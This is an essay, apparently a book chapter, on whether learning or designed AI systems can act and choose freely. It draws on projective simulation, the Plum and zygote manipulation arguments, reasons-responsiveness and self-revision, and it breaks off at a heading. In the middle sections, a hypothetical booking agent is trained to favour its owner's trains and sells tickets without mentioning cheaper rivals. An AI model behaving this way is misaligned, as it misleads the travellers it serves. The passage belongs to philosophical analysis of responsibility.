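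Räz's notion of agency doesn't require reasons, intentions or consciousness, so it is weaker than the intentional agency in List's account of free will. He tests the idea on a learning program simple enough to work through by hand.

### How projective simulation works

The memory of this program is a network of "clips". Each clip records a percept (something the program has sensed), an action, or a short sequence of percepts and actions. Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe how it goes from a percept to an action:

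1. A percept arrives and activates the matching clip.
2. Activity passes at random from one clip to another. Each connection has a weight, and activity is more likely to take a connection with a larger weight.
3. When this random walk reaches a clip for an action, the program normally performs the action.
4. If the action earns a reward, the connections that led to it gain weight.

In the simplest networks, every percept connects directly to every action. If *h*(*s*, *a*) is the weight of the connection from percept *s* to action *a*, the probability of the action is:

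*p*(*a*|*s*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) ÷ the sum of the weights from *s* to all the actions

### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate the program with a game. An attacker and a defender face each other at one of a row of doors. Before trying the next door to the left or right, the attacker shows one of two arrows. The program plays the defender and has to get to the same door. It can tell the arrows apart, but at first nothing in its memory links either one to a direction.

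All the weights start at 1, so each move has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. Suppose the attacker shows a right arrow, and the defender happens to move right and blocks the door. The reward adds 1 to the weight of that connection, so the next time a right arrow appears, the probability of moving right is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3. A wrong move earns no reward and leaves the weights unchanged. After *n* rewards, the probability of moving right is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten rewards and 99/100 after 98.

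The standard version also forgets:

new *h* = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate of forgetting. The reward, λ, is 1 for a connection that has just led to a successful move and 0 for every other connection. Forgetting pulls each weight back towards 1. If γ is 0.1, a weight of 3 becomes 3.8 after a reward and 2.8 without one. No weight can then rise above 11, because at 11 forgetting subtracts 0.1 × 10 = 1, as much as a reward adds. The defender can therefore never do better than 11/12, or about 92%.

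Briegel and De las Cuevas simulated 1,000 defenders at each of several rates of forgetting, and reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. The defenders that forgot least came closest to perfect play before the reversal, but took longest to recover from it. In one version, as Räz points out, the success rate fell from over 90% to under 10%, then returned to its earlier level. Moving at random would have succeeded half the time, so just after the reversal the defenders did worse than if they had learned nothing.

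The weights explain the slow recovery. A defender with no forgetting and 98 rewards for one arrow has weights of 99 and 1. After the reversal, it has a 1% chance of making the correct move, and its mistakes don't reduce the 99. On average, the arrow would have to appear about 610 more times before the two moves were equally likely. With forgetting (γ = 0.1) and weights of 11 and 1, ten failures in a row would cut the larger weight to about 4.5, raising the chance of a correct move from 8% to 18% without any reward.

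The "simulation" in the program's name comes from its ability to reach an action in memory without performing it. In one version, each connection carries a tag that records whether it led to a reward the last time. If the walk arrives at a move without a good tag, the program returns to the percept and tries again, up to a fixed number of tries. A defender with a 2/3 chance of reaching the right move on each try gets it right within two tries with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9. This is closer to what McCarthy means by choosing, since the program can evaluate a move and reject it.

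### Räz's comparison

Räz argues that the defender's move in the first round is not an action, because the designers set the network, the possible moves and the starting weights, and a random number determines the rest. After training, the weights depend on the defender's past moves and their results. Räz calls these weights simple "reasons" that belong to the program, and counts its later moves as very rudimentary actions.

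He contrasts this defender with a machine that designers have wired to follow the arrows and with one that always moves at random. He also considers a cleverer machine, which repeats the same move in response to an arrow until that move fails, then switches to the other move.

| Machine | Before the reversal | Just after | Later | Does Räz count it as a possible agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired to follow the arrows | Always right | Always wrong | Always wrong | No |
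| Random | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time | No |
| Learns by projective simulation | Rises from half to over 90% | Under 10% | Over 90% again | Yes, in a rudimentary way |
| Switches after a failure | At most one mistake per arrow | One mistake per arrow | Always right | No |

The switching machine plays better than the learning machine, and its moves also depend on its past. Räz still excludes it because its designers specified its response to every possible situation. He writes that it is no more than a database that stores an output for every possible history. A real learner's mechanism must change as the learner interacts with its surroundings.

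This is the weakest step in his argument. By Ashby's reasoning, a single unchanging rule also governs the learning program, and a large enough database could store the program's move for every possible history and series of random draws. The move that the switching machine links to each arrow also changes.

The two differ in how much their designers assumed. The switching machine works well only if one failure proves that the other move is right. If the attacker's arrows were truthful just 80% of the time, the switching machine would succeed in about 68% of rounds, because it would abandon the better move after every false arrow. The learning program, without forgetting, would gradually approach 80%. Its designers left more to be learned from experience, but this is a difference of degree, and Räz needs a difference in kind.

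He has better examples in harder environments, such as a maze of six squares by nine in which the program gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. If every square could be either open or a wall, there would be about 18 million billion layouts (many with no route), far too many for designers to store an answer to each. The program at first wanders for several hundred steps, but with training, and without being given the route, it gets this down to about 15, close to the minimum of 14. Each connection it uses "glows" for a while, and the reward strengthens connections in proportion to their remaining glow, much as an eligibility trace marks a synapse for later change. Training worked best when the glow faded by 7% per step, which gives a move made ten steps before the goal about half as much credit as the last one.

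Experience can also add to the network itself. *Projective simulation with generalization* (Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that creates clips for categories, such as "any left arrow". Räz discusses this version using the example of an attacker that can go in four directions and shows an arrow in a new colour every time. The basic program never receives the same percept twice, so its success rate never rises above one in four. The version with categories learns to ignore the colour, although its designers still had to tell it that arrows have colours and directions.

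These cases show that learning can produce behaviour that no designer specified, but so can other methods. A program with a fixed procedure could map the walls as it wandered and then calculate the shortest route. It too would find a route that nobody had given it, but by the standard Räz applies to the switching machine, it would presumably not be an agent.

### A primitive freedom

In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2011) claims that projective simulation gives a machine a primitive kind of freedom. He begins with simple animals such as roundworms, whose behaviour depends on what is stimulating them now. An animal that can recall an experience without immediately acting on it is less tied to the present, but Briegel describes it as still "enslaved by its past", because its past determines what it does.

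Briegel proposes adding chance to the program's memory rather than to its movements, because he accepts that random action is not the same as free action. The program can then recombine clips into episodes that never happened and act on those. The new episodes are variations on real experience, so many of them will make sense, and the program can try them out in memory before acting.

This is a plausible account of how a machine could come up with something new, but a less convincing account of freedom. If the past is a kind of slavery, it is hard to see how random changes to what the past left behind would give the program control. The variations are useful because the program keeps the ones that earn rewards, and somebody else has decided what earns a reward. Briegel says he is not explaining consciousness, conscious choice or the nature of human freedom, though he adds, to be provocative,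 that people could build free robots even if their own freedom were an illusion.

### Can an agent own an undetermined act?

Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller later used the program against the objection from luck. *A Chance for Attributable Agency* (Briegel and Müller, 2015) asks when an event counts as something an agent did, such as a cat pushing a book off a table. They find the consequence argument persuasive, so they think the cat made no real difference if determinism is true. But if determinism is false, the fall seems to be due to chance.

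Van Inwagen's replay argument supports the second half of this dilemma. It resembles the case of Kane's businesswoman and her 100 copies, except that one agent goes through the same moment repeatedly. If the cat pushes the book in only 70 of 100 replays, what actually happened looks like the toss of a weighted coin.

Briegel and Müller reply that this description leaves out everything that goes on inside the agent. In projective simulation, activity passes through a series of clips, and the probability of each step is a "concrete trace of the agent's history". A coin has no such history. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, work through an example in which a cat sits on the floor beside its owner's sunny desk. Three memories can become active:

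- The first is of the warmth of the desk. The cat then either jumps up or goes on to the second memory.
- The second is of getting attention by disturbing the owner. Again the cat either jumps up or goes on.
- The third is of the owner brushing the cat off the desk. The cat then either walks away or returns to the first memory.

If both options are equally likely at every step, the cat jumps up with a probability of 6/7. If it walks away instead, it does so because it remembers landing on the floor. The replays therefore differ in what the cat remembers just before it acts, as well as in what it does. What happens next also changes the weights, so the episode helps shape the cat's later behaviour.

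This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an undetermined act must come from nowhere, but the problem of luck still arises one step earlier. In two replays, the cat could have the same history and weights and have just remembered getting attention, yet jump in one and go on to remember the owner's hand in the other. Nothing it has learned explains the difference, and Briegel and Müller accept that no such explanation exists. Their reply also requires a walk with several steps. In the basic invasion game, only one step separates the arrow from the move, so the move is a weighted draw, although learning has set the weights.

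They also object that replays are not well defined, because agents are open to their surroundings and a cosmic ray might strike the cat in one replay and miss it in another. That only adds another source of chance. Their case is strongest if it is limited to their own claim that we can attribute the act to the agent. They do not claim that the agent would deserve praise or blame.

The attribution probably does not depend on indeterminism. Briegel and Müller concede in their article that a program using pseudo-random numbers would behave similarly in most situations, and that they therefore have something to offer compatibilists. Their later book, *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), takes a firmer line, describing indeterminism as a key resource for agency in general, though they say their account does not necessarily settle what human agency is based on. Schmidtke (2025) reports in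 *Can a quantum system have agency?*, an article for the University of Konstanz, that they see quantum indeterminism as key to "genuine agency". But two defenders could have the same weights and the same record of blocked attacks, and differ only in where their random numbers came from. Everything Briegel and Müller say about the trace of an agent's history would be true of both.

### What the designers still decide

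Räz admits that the designers of the basic program fix both the connections in its network and its learning rule, but he answers that they can leave more of this to the program. The version with categories adds to its own network, and Müller and Briegel mention others that adjust their own learning settings. Yet a program that adjusts its rate of forgetting does so by a further rule, which the designers supply. They can let the program revise that rule too, and so on for many stages, but as in Strawson's regress, the process has to start with something the program did not acquire.

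The reward is a more serious difficulty than the rule. The designers decided that blocking the attacker would count as success. If they had rewarded the defender for getting out of the way, the same program would have become just as good at letting attackers in. Räz says the trained probabilities are not up to the designers, which is true of the exact numbers, since they depend on the defender's early luck. But as long as the arrows keep their meaning, a defender that forgets little will almost certainly end up making the moves the designers chose to reward.

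Müller and Briegel recognise part of this problem. They require a free agent's behaviour to make sense *for the agent*. For an animal, they explain this by what it needs and what is good for it, but they admit that it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an artefact.

Still, children don't decide what will hurt or taste sweet, or how their synapses will change as a result. If a mechanism belonged only to an agent that supplied its own rewards and learning rule, no person's mechanism would be their own. So it is reasonable to say that learning makes a mechanism partly the system's own. People can later make theirs more their own by rejecting a reward, as trainee taxi drivers do when they stop pursuing the licence, but nothing in the defender's network could lead it to decide that blocking doors is not worth doing.

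### A copy that has learned nothing

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a trained defender, 99 and 1 for each arrow, into a new machine that runs the same program. The copy has never faced an attacker, but it makes the right move 99 times out of 100. If it uses the same seed for its random draws, it makes the same moves as the original. It would also recover from a reversal at the same rate. Räz's thesis implies that the original acts and the copy does not, because the copy did not acquire its mechanism by learning.

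Räz could accept this result. He notes that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also treat ownership as essentially historical. On that view, however, ownership makes no difference to anything either machine does or would do. List's test for causal control, for example, depends on what would happen if the agent's aims and beliefs were different, so the result must be the same for both machines.

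A defender of the thesis might say instead that the copy inherits the original's learning. That description is natural when someone moves a program to a new computer and deletes the old version. But if one machine's learning can make a mechanism belong to another machine, it is unclear why a designer's learning could not do the same. If an engineer spent a month finding out which moves succeed and then wired them into Räz's hard-wired machine, that machine would have inherited what the engineer learned.

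Perhaps the copy comes to own its mechanism once it starts learning for itself, but its first reward only changes a weight from 99 to 100. If that is enough, ownership takes very little learning. If ownership requires the copy to learn the rest for itself, the copy will never own the mechanism, because it already knows almost everything about the game.

Räz objected both that the hard-wired machine had not learned its mechanism and that it could never learn one. Only the first objection applies to the copy. If the engineer switches off the original's learning rule, the original has learned its mechanism but can no longer learn. When the arrows then reverse, the copy eventually recovers, while the original keeps making the wrong move 99 times out of 100. Control over what happens next therefore depends on whether a system can still learn, regardless of how it acquired its current mechanism.

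History matters to what a system can take credit for. An exact duplicate of a London taxi driver, made this morning, could work out a route to Victoria Station and drive there because a passenger asked. It would be odd to deny that the duplicate is acting. But it never spent three years learning the streets, though it seems to remember doing so, and it should get no credit for that effort. If this is right, Räz's condition bears on who made an agent what it is, but is too strong as a condition for acting at all.

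### Competence without learning

Natural selection also installs mechanisms that work, such as those that let a foal stand and walk within hours of birth. Müller and Briegel distinguish built-in reflexes from firm habits that an agent has acquired by learning. Both are rigid, but a habit developed from behaviour that was once flexible. This is a good way to distinguish a practised driver's automatic left turn from a knee-jerk reflex.

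An inherited mechanism can be flexible. Suppose a tiger were born able to compare several escape routes and take a good one. Its first escape would depend on where it was and what it was trying to avoid, just as its second would. It is hard to see why only the second should count as the tiger's own act.

The same difficulty arises for programs. McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses program counts as choosing because it compares its possible moves, though it may never have learned anything. The basic defender has learned, but it would fail McCarthy's test because it goes from the arrow to a move without comparing results. Räz would reverse both verdicts. McCarthy's test seems the better guide to whether a system is choosing now, because it concerns what the system does with its options.

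Räz could say that evolution is a kind of learning, since selection preserves what works, much as a reward does. But the tiger's ancestors did that learning, not the tiger. If their trial and error can make the mechanism the tiger's own, an engineer's trial and error should be able to do the same for a machine.

A weaker thesis avoids most of these problems. Müller and Briegel write that free agents "have to be learning agents", which could mean just that they must be able to learn, whatever they started with. The copy and the tiger would both meet this requirement. Even this is probably too strong for a single choice. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming lasting new memories may find it harder to avoid a dish they disliked last week, but they can still read a menu, think about what they would like and choose it.

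## Does it matter that someone else designed the system and its training?

A program that learns still follows a learning rule and pursues rewards that people picked. This revives an old objection to machines. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished building, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, a machine's designers do any choosing there is.

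Turing replied that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn, but that this did not show that none could. If any digital computer can learn, he argued, Babbage's engine could have done so too, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated that computer. Others had objected that machines never do anything really new. Turing answered that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He added that machines often surprised him, because someone can know the facts a program starts from without knowing everything that follows from them.

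Turing's best reply to Lovelace was to propose writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher might know very little about what was going on inside the program, yet still be able to predict some of its behaviour. Lovelace's description doesn't fit such a machine well, and it fits a language model even less, since no developer could work out the model's billions of weights by hand.

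But this reply only addresses what designers know, and the objection can also be about what they want. Parents can set out to raise an obedient child without knowing anything about synapses, and a developer can decide what to reward a network for without being able to explain how it works. Frank Martela of Aalto University, whom Hudson quotes in a news release, warns that developers who instruct an AI how to behave also pass on their own moral convictions. Two modern arguments about people develop this version of the objection.

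### Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes a professor called Plum who is considering whether to kill someone called White. The story has four versions, which De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, summarise:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill. He would not have done so otherwise.
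- **Case 2:** The neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he often reasons selfishly and will eventually decide to kill White.
- **Case 3:** Plum grows up in a selfish society, which gives him the same tendencies.
- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. He comes to have the same tendencies and makes the same decision, without any manipulators.

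Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He wants to have the desire he acts on, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained in some situations where his reasons were different. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
3. So he is not responsible in Case 4.
4. The best explanation is that, in every case, factors beyond his control determined his decision.
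5. So nobody whose decisions are determined in this way is responsible for them.

"Responsible" here means deserving blame or praise in the basic sense. Pereboom doesn't claim rejecting the argument would be irrational. He thinks many people accept determinism calmly because they haven't faced what it implies. The neuroscientists make the outside causes hard to ignore, and he then removes the neuroscientists but keeps outside causes.

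### A person made for a purpose

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. So she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think carefully, judge it best to perform a certain act, and so bring about the event. She never has to interfere with him again. The zygote argument has two premises:

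1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes the origin of Ernie's zygote from that of any other zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for what they do.

Mickelson considers this argument invalid and suggests instead that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. He would not have created himself even if the laws of nature were not deterministic. If this is right, Ernie's story supports scepticism about everyone's free will, as Strawson's regress does, but gives no special reason to worry about determinism.

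### From Diana to a developer

Suppose a rail company pays for the train-booking agent and wants it to favour the company's own trains. The developer picks training data in which clerks recommend those trains, rewards the agent for booking them, and gives it the character of a loyal employee. The agent then books the company's 9:10 train rather than a rival's 10:40.

This is most like Case 2. If the developer had instead altered the agent's internal activity during this one booking, it would be more like Case 1. If the agent favoured the company only because many of its training texts happened to praise the company, it would be more like Case 3. Case 4 has no obvious counterpart among machines, since people design all of them.

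A developer has much less control than Diana. Training produces some unwelcome tendencies, as Cursor found when Composer learned to issue invalid commands. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that Pereboom's neuroscientists are closer to human designers because they are fallible. But a manipulator's uncertainty doesn't seem to make the victim responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation in which the victim has a small chance of losing consciousness just before deciding. The outcome is no longer certain, but a victim who goes on to kill still doesn't seem responsible. For the same reason, adding a random draw to the booking agent would not make its preference any more its own.

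The objection to the agent can therefore be put like this:

1. The agent booked the 9:10 because of a preference that its developer designed it to have.
2. A system does not choose freely if it acts on a preference that someone else designed it to have.
3. So the agent did not choose freely.

The dispute is over the second premise. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä hold that a determined agent can be responsible if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values, but that a robot's design prevents this. They therefore have to explain how design differs from the genes and upbringing that shape a person. Hallman (2023) assumes there is no relevant difference and draws the opposite conclusion from Mele's story: since an AI system would not have free will, neither would people if they were determined in a similar way.

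### Accepting that a designed agent can be free

Some compatibilists reject the first premise of both arguments about people. Frankfurt held that what we are matters, not how we came to be that way, so a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson saw no difference between natural causes and a designer's purposes that would be relevant to freedom. He thought that if one kind of determination undermined freedom, so would the other. Mele himself says that Ernie should strike compatibilists as free and responsible.

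John Martin Fischer supports this view of Ernie with a more ordinary case in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. A couple conceives Ernie in the usual way. In one version, they do it because they want him to perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention is irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for that act. This seems right, because an Ernie with the same zygote and life would reason the same way even if his parents had conceived him by accident. Similarly, two booking agents could have identical weights even if a developer planned the first agent's preference and a mistake in the data produced the second's.

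It is harder to say that Plum is responsible in Case 1. Michael McKenna responds by reversing the argument. He thinks someone with an open mind should begin with Case 4 and admit to not knowing whether an ordinary determined person is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, that person should be equally unsure about Case 1. McKenna supports this with real cases in which people change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report.

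The reversal shows that the similarities between the cases can't settle the matter, because we can use them to argue in either direction. The answer depends on which verdict we trust more. Most people are probably surer of their verdict on Case 1, but they may be blaming the neuroscientists and wrongly inferring that Plum is innocent, when he and the neuroscientists could both be to blame for the murder.

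De Marco and Cyr describe a case that tests this suspicion. Natalie, one of the kindest people alive, goes to sleep during a strange electromagnetic storm that changes her values. The next day she calmly decides to kill her neighbour. The case has no manipulator, so anyone who still thinks she isn't responsible must be reacting to something else. It may be the sudden replacement of her values. That would also explain why Ernie seems freer than Plum does in Case 1, since Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to replace.

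Stephen Kearns poses a dilemma for the argument's defenders. If the manipulation itself removes Plum's responsibility, then he differs from ordinary people whose actions are determined, and the second premise is false. If it does not, there should be equally convincing cases without manipulation, and Kearns offers several in which people whose actions are determined don't seem to lack responsibility. Pereboom can answer that manipulation only makes us notice the causes, which were always enough to remove responsibility. Natalie's case gives this reply some support, but a sudden change of character is not a typical result of determinism.

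### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a compatibilist account in the 1990s in which responsibility depends on both reasons and history. They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if the mechanism that actually produces it, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

To test the first condition, we keep the mechanism the same and imagine different circumstances. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. There must also be at least one possible situation in which it has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. The second requirement is deliberately weak, because people often ignore good reasons they recognise, and we still hold them responsible.

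Pereboom uses numbers to argue that Plum can pass this test in Case 1. In the actual circumstances, 15 units of selfishness are just enough to guarantee that Plum decides to kill, and the neuroscientists produce exactly 15. If he had just heard that his pay rise was bigger than expected, 16 units would have been needed, so with 15 he would have refrained. A pay rise is an odd example, since it might improve Plum's mood without giving him a reason not to kill. But Pereboom also specifies that Plum would have refrained in some situations where his reasons were different, which is enough to pass the test.

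Testers can run the same kind of test on a network. Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair asks an agent for a train, and a tester adds that the 9:10 has no ramp, leaving the weights unchanged. If the agent now books the 10:40, it may have responded to the reason, or it may just have learned to avoid any train mentioned near the word "wheelchair". The tester can check by saying instead that the 9:10 has a ramp and the 10:40 does not. Developers can repeat such tests thousands of times from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a person. An agent that booked the company's train whatever the traveller needed would fail because its preference was too rigid, not because a developer had put it there.

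### Taking a mechanism as one's own

Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts:

1. They see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world.
2. They accept that other people can fairly praise or blame them for what they do.
3. They base this view of themselves on the evidence in an appropriate way.

During childhood, people normally come to accept responsibility for acting on ordinary deliberation. A girl hits her brother, sees that he is crying because of her, and is told by her parents that she should not have done it. After many such episodes, she comes to see that they can be right to blame her. She doesn't need to know anything about the brain processes involved, and once she has accepted this responsibility, she doesn't have to accept it again for each decision. Räz's thesis that agents must acquire their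 mechanisms by learning is different, since a person could learn a mechanism without accepting responsibility for acting on it, or accept responsibility for acting on one they were born with.

A sincere sceptic who believes that nobody deserves blame seems not to meet the second part. This is awkward, because a person could then escape responsibility by being convinced by a philosophical argument.

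For a trained network, the third part is probably the hardest to meet. A developer could easily train the booking agent to write "I take responsibility for my bookings", but the sentence might have no connection with what the agent had done. A better sign would be a lasting view of itself that depended on its record. Suppose a developer gave one copy of the agent a history of careful bookings and another copy a history of careless ones. If each then described its own reliability accurately, and used that description to decide when to check its work, this would be some evidence of the first and third parts. It is less clear what would show that a network, or a small child who has learned to say sorry, accepted blame as fair, since either might change its behaviour after criticism only because such changes had been rewarded.

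Fischer's view of Plum depends on this condition. He thinks Plum does not own the mechanism that produces his decision in Case 1, where the neuroscientists interfere directly. In Case 2 they program Plum at the start of his life, but Fischer sees no reason why the resulting mechanism could not be Plum's own. He thinks the same about Ernie. So on his account a designed network could also own its mechanism, provided it had the right history after its designer finished.

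Pereboom objects that Plum owns his mechanism in Case 1 just as much as in Case 2. Disappointing news can make people behave badly, and a bad smell can make them judge others more harshly, but we do not usually say that their reasoning has stopped being their own. The button has the same kind of brief effect. Pereboom also points out that manipulators could cause someone to satisfy the ownership condition itself, as Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge.

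The comparison with smells makes it hard for Fischer to say that every brief outside influence takes away ownership. He could reply that the button guarantees Plum's decision, but if determinism is true, a smell together with everything else about the situation can also guarantee a decision. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, draws a more radical distinction, arguing that the direct manipulation in Case 1 prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. If that is correct, the case is too unusual to tell us anything about people who do act intentionally.

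Philosophers who think that history matters also disagree about whether an agent needs a certain kind of past or only has to avoid a bad one. Mele illustrates a bad past with Sweet Sally, who, like Natalie, is extremely kind. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately made himself cruel. Sally and Chuck each then kill someone, but many people blame only Chuck. A rule against overriding someone's values in this way would explain the difference. Fischer, in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), prefers a positive condition, which requires that something in particular happened in the agent's past.

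A network that has just finished its first training easily passes Mele's kind of test, because it had no earlier values for the developer to override. Retraining a finished model to have different values is more like what happened to Sally. Under Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition, however, even the newly trained network would have to take its mechanism as its own before it qualified.

### Whether a designer takes over the choice

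Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias think the relevant difference lies in what they call the causal source of an act. Roughly, this is the factor whose changes are most reliably followed by changes in the act, across a range of circumstances. When an ordinary person travels home, the source is usually their own decision, but in Plum's case it is the neuroscientists' intention.

Gudmunsen thinks this is nearly right, but accepts an objection from Hannah Tierney and David Glick. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. Even if the pothole were the causal source of the crash, the driver would still be responsible. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that an agent loses autonomy only when the source of its act is *another agent's* action. On this view, evolution and chance do not take away autonomy, and other people are the source of only some of what an ordinary person does. A designed machine's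 developer is usually the source of its acts, but Gudmunsen suggests that a developer might be able to avoid this by letting artificial agents evolve.

A designer can be the source of one part of a decision and not of another. If the developer had wanted the booking agent to favour the rival, it would probably have booked the 10:40, so the developer may be the source of its preference between companies. But if the company it favours also runs an 8:40, and the agent picked the 9:10 because the traveller could not reach the station earlier, then the agent's handling of that request explains why it booked the 9:10 rather than the 8:40.

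On Gudmunsen's proposal, the booking agent lacks autonomy in acting on its preference if a developer's action is the source of that preference, whether the developer planned it or caused it by mistake. But the proposal implies that if a random fault in the training computer had produced exactly the same weights, the agent could be autonomous when it acted on the preference, although it would respond to every request in the same way. The preference's history does affect whom else we should blame. If a developer planned the preference and it led travellers to buy more expensive tickets, the developer would share the blame, even if the agent had as much control over its bookings as one whose preference came from a random fault.

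Designers can also wrong what they design. Bartek Chomanski argues that it would be manipulative to program artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because this would leave them only one realistic way to live, even if they could reflect on their desires. That may be a good reason not to make them. But such a servant could still compare two ways of helping someone and choose the better one, much as a doctor whose parents pushed him into medicine can choose between treatments for a patient.

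A designer who has done wrong may also be in no position to blame the agent it designed. Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. It would seem absurd for that God to blame Ernie. Todd takes this as evidence that determined people are not blameworthy. Matt King replies that this explanation would apply to anyone who blamed Ernie, so it doesn't explain why it is especially wrong for God to blame him. The rail company would be in a similar position if it blamed the agent for favouring the company's trains.

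### Whether revision can wash out the design

Suppose a woman's parents raised her in a cult that taught its members to obey the leader and never to lie to one another. Gudmunsen thinks someone indoctrinated from birth would probably lack autonomy in many of their actions. At 25, the woman discovers that the leader has lied about money. She judges him by the standard of honesty he taught her, starts reading books he had banned, and leaves. Over the next ten years, she stops valuing obedience and comes to think she should be honest with outsiders too.

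The standard she used came from the cult, but this can't disqualify her revision, because everyone's first standards come from somewhere else. She used one of the cult's values to criticise another, looked for evidence beyond what the cult had selected, and changed how she applied the value she kept. She could later question honesty too. All this gives her more control over her values than she had at 25.

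An AI system could in principle do something similar. Suppose the developer also trained the booking agent to be honest with travellers, and allowed it to edit its weights. The agent reviews its past bookings and finds that it often sold the company's tickets without mentioning that a rival's were cheaper. It judges this dishonest and removes its preference for the company's tickets. Its standard came from its training, as hers came from the cult. Fan and colleagues' model did less, because it judged its edits by a standard that researchers had set for the task and did not use that standard to question any of its other aims.

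However, self-revision can erase the starting point a designer chose while still following the designer's standard. The single unit described earlier lost almost every trace of its starting weight, but its target still determined where the weight ended up. With a target of 1 instead of 3, the weight would have approached 0.5 instead of 1.5. Similarly, if the developer's software rejected every edit that reduced the company's sales, the agent could revise itself many times and only get better at selling the company's tickets.

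For this reason, the woman's freedom to question her standards matters more than how many times she has revised herself. It also matters that the cult could not veto the result. A developer may have good reasons to keep a veto over a model's edits, since a model can revise itself badly, as one of Fan and colleagues' smaller models did when its accuracy fell to zero. But the veto also limits how far the model can move away from its design.

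None of this would satisfy an incompatibilist, because Diana could have assembled the woman's zygote so that it would grow into someone who left the cult. Even the woman's rebellion would then have been part of Diana's plan. A compatibilist can reply that the plan would not have made the woman's reasoning any worse or given the cult any more control over her.

McKenna has suggested that people like Sally are as responsible as anyone else for what they do after the manipulation, but responsible for fewer things, because they are not responsible for the character they act from. This is hard to believe of Sally on her first morning, but it fits the woman who left the cult quite well. At 25 she could be responsible for telling a friend the truth without being responsible for valuing honesty. By 35 she would be partly responsible for valuing honesty towards outsiders. A newly trained agent might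 likewise be able to choose a train without being responsible for the preferences that guided its choice.

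## Does choosing require life or consciousness?

Some biologists and philosophers think a system can act for itself only if its own activity keeps it in existence. The woman who left the cult meets this condition. While she was revising her values, her body was also replacing the proteins in her brain, most of them many times over. A language model that edits its weights doesn't meet it, because people make its chips, pay for its electricity and replace the parts that fail. Others think that a chooser must be able to feel. A bacterium seems to meet the first condition but probably not the second, so the two need separate arguments.

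### Wholes that build themselves

The biologist Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, argues that present robots lack free will because they do not make themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Free will requires a self, and therefore a boundary between the agent and everything else.
2. A metal casing is not enough to create this boundary. Control over the system must come from inside it.
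3. This is true only of a "Kantian whole", whose parts depend for their existence on the whole. (The name refers to Immanuel Kant's definition of an organised whole.)
4. Organisms are Kantian wholes. Robots are not, because people gather their materials, assemble them and program their goals.
5. So present robots do not have free will.

A Mars rover can travel on its own, but Farnsworth regards it as a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its human design team together seem to have the right kind of boundary.

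A set of chemical reactions is a Kantian whole if molecules in the set speed up every reaction and the reactions can make all those molecules from raw materials. Suppose the raw materials are A and B. One reaction joins them into AB, and another joins them in the reverse order, into BA. If BA speeds up the first reaction and AB speeds up the second, each product helps to make the other. A bacterium does this on a much larger scale and also builds the membrane that encloses its reactions.

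Nobody would say that AB and BA make choices, and Farnsworth adds further conditions. An agent must have more than one possible action, use a model of itself to predict the result of each, and compare those results against a goal of its own. He thinks computers could meet the computational conditions fairly easily, which leaves self-construction as the main obstacle for robots.

Farnsworth requires self-construction partly as a reply to Strawson's regress, since an organism shapes the body that later acts. But his account of goals weakens this reply. A bacterium swims towards sugar but cannot change the settings that control when it swims and when it tumbles, so Farnsworth credits it with one level of will. An agent that could adjust such settings to serve a higher goal would have two levels, which he calls deep free will and attributes to most or all vertebrates. He concedes that the highest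 goal must come from evolution, design or chance, however many levels there are.

If a vertebrate can be free even though evolution supplied its highest goal, a robot cannot be disqualified just because a designer supplied its highest goal. Farnsworth could answer that an organism has to pursue its goal to survive. A bacterium that stopped seeking food would eventually die, whereas a rover that stopped exploring could sit undamaged for years. This is a real difference, but it concerns whether the system needs its goal to survive, not where the goal came from.

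### Organisms as causes

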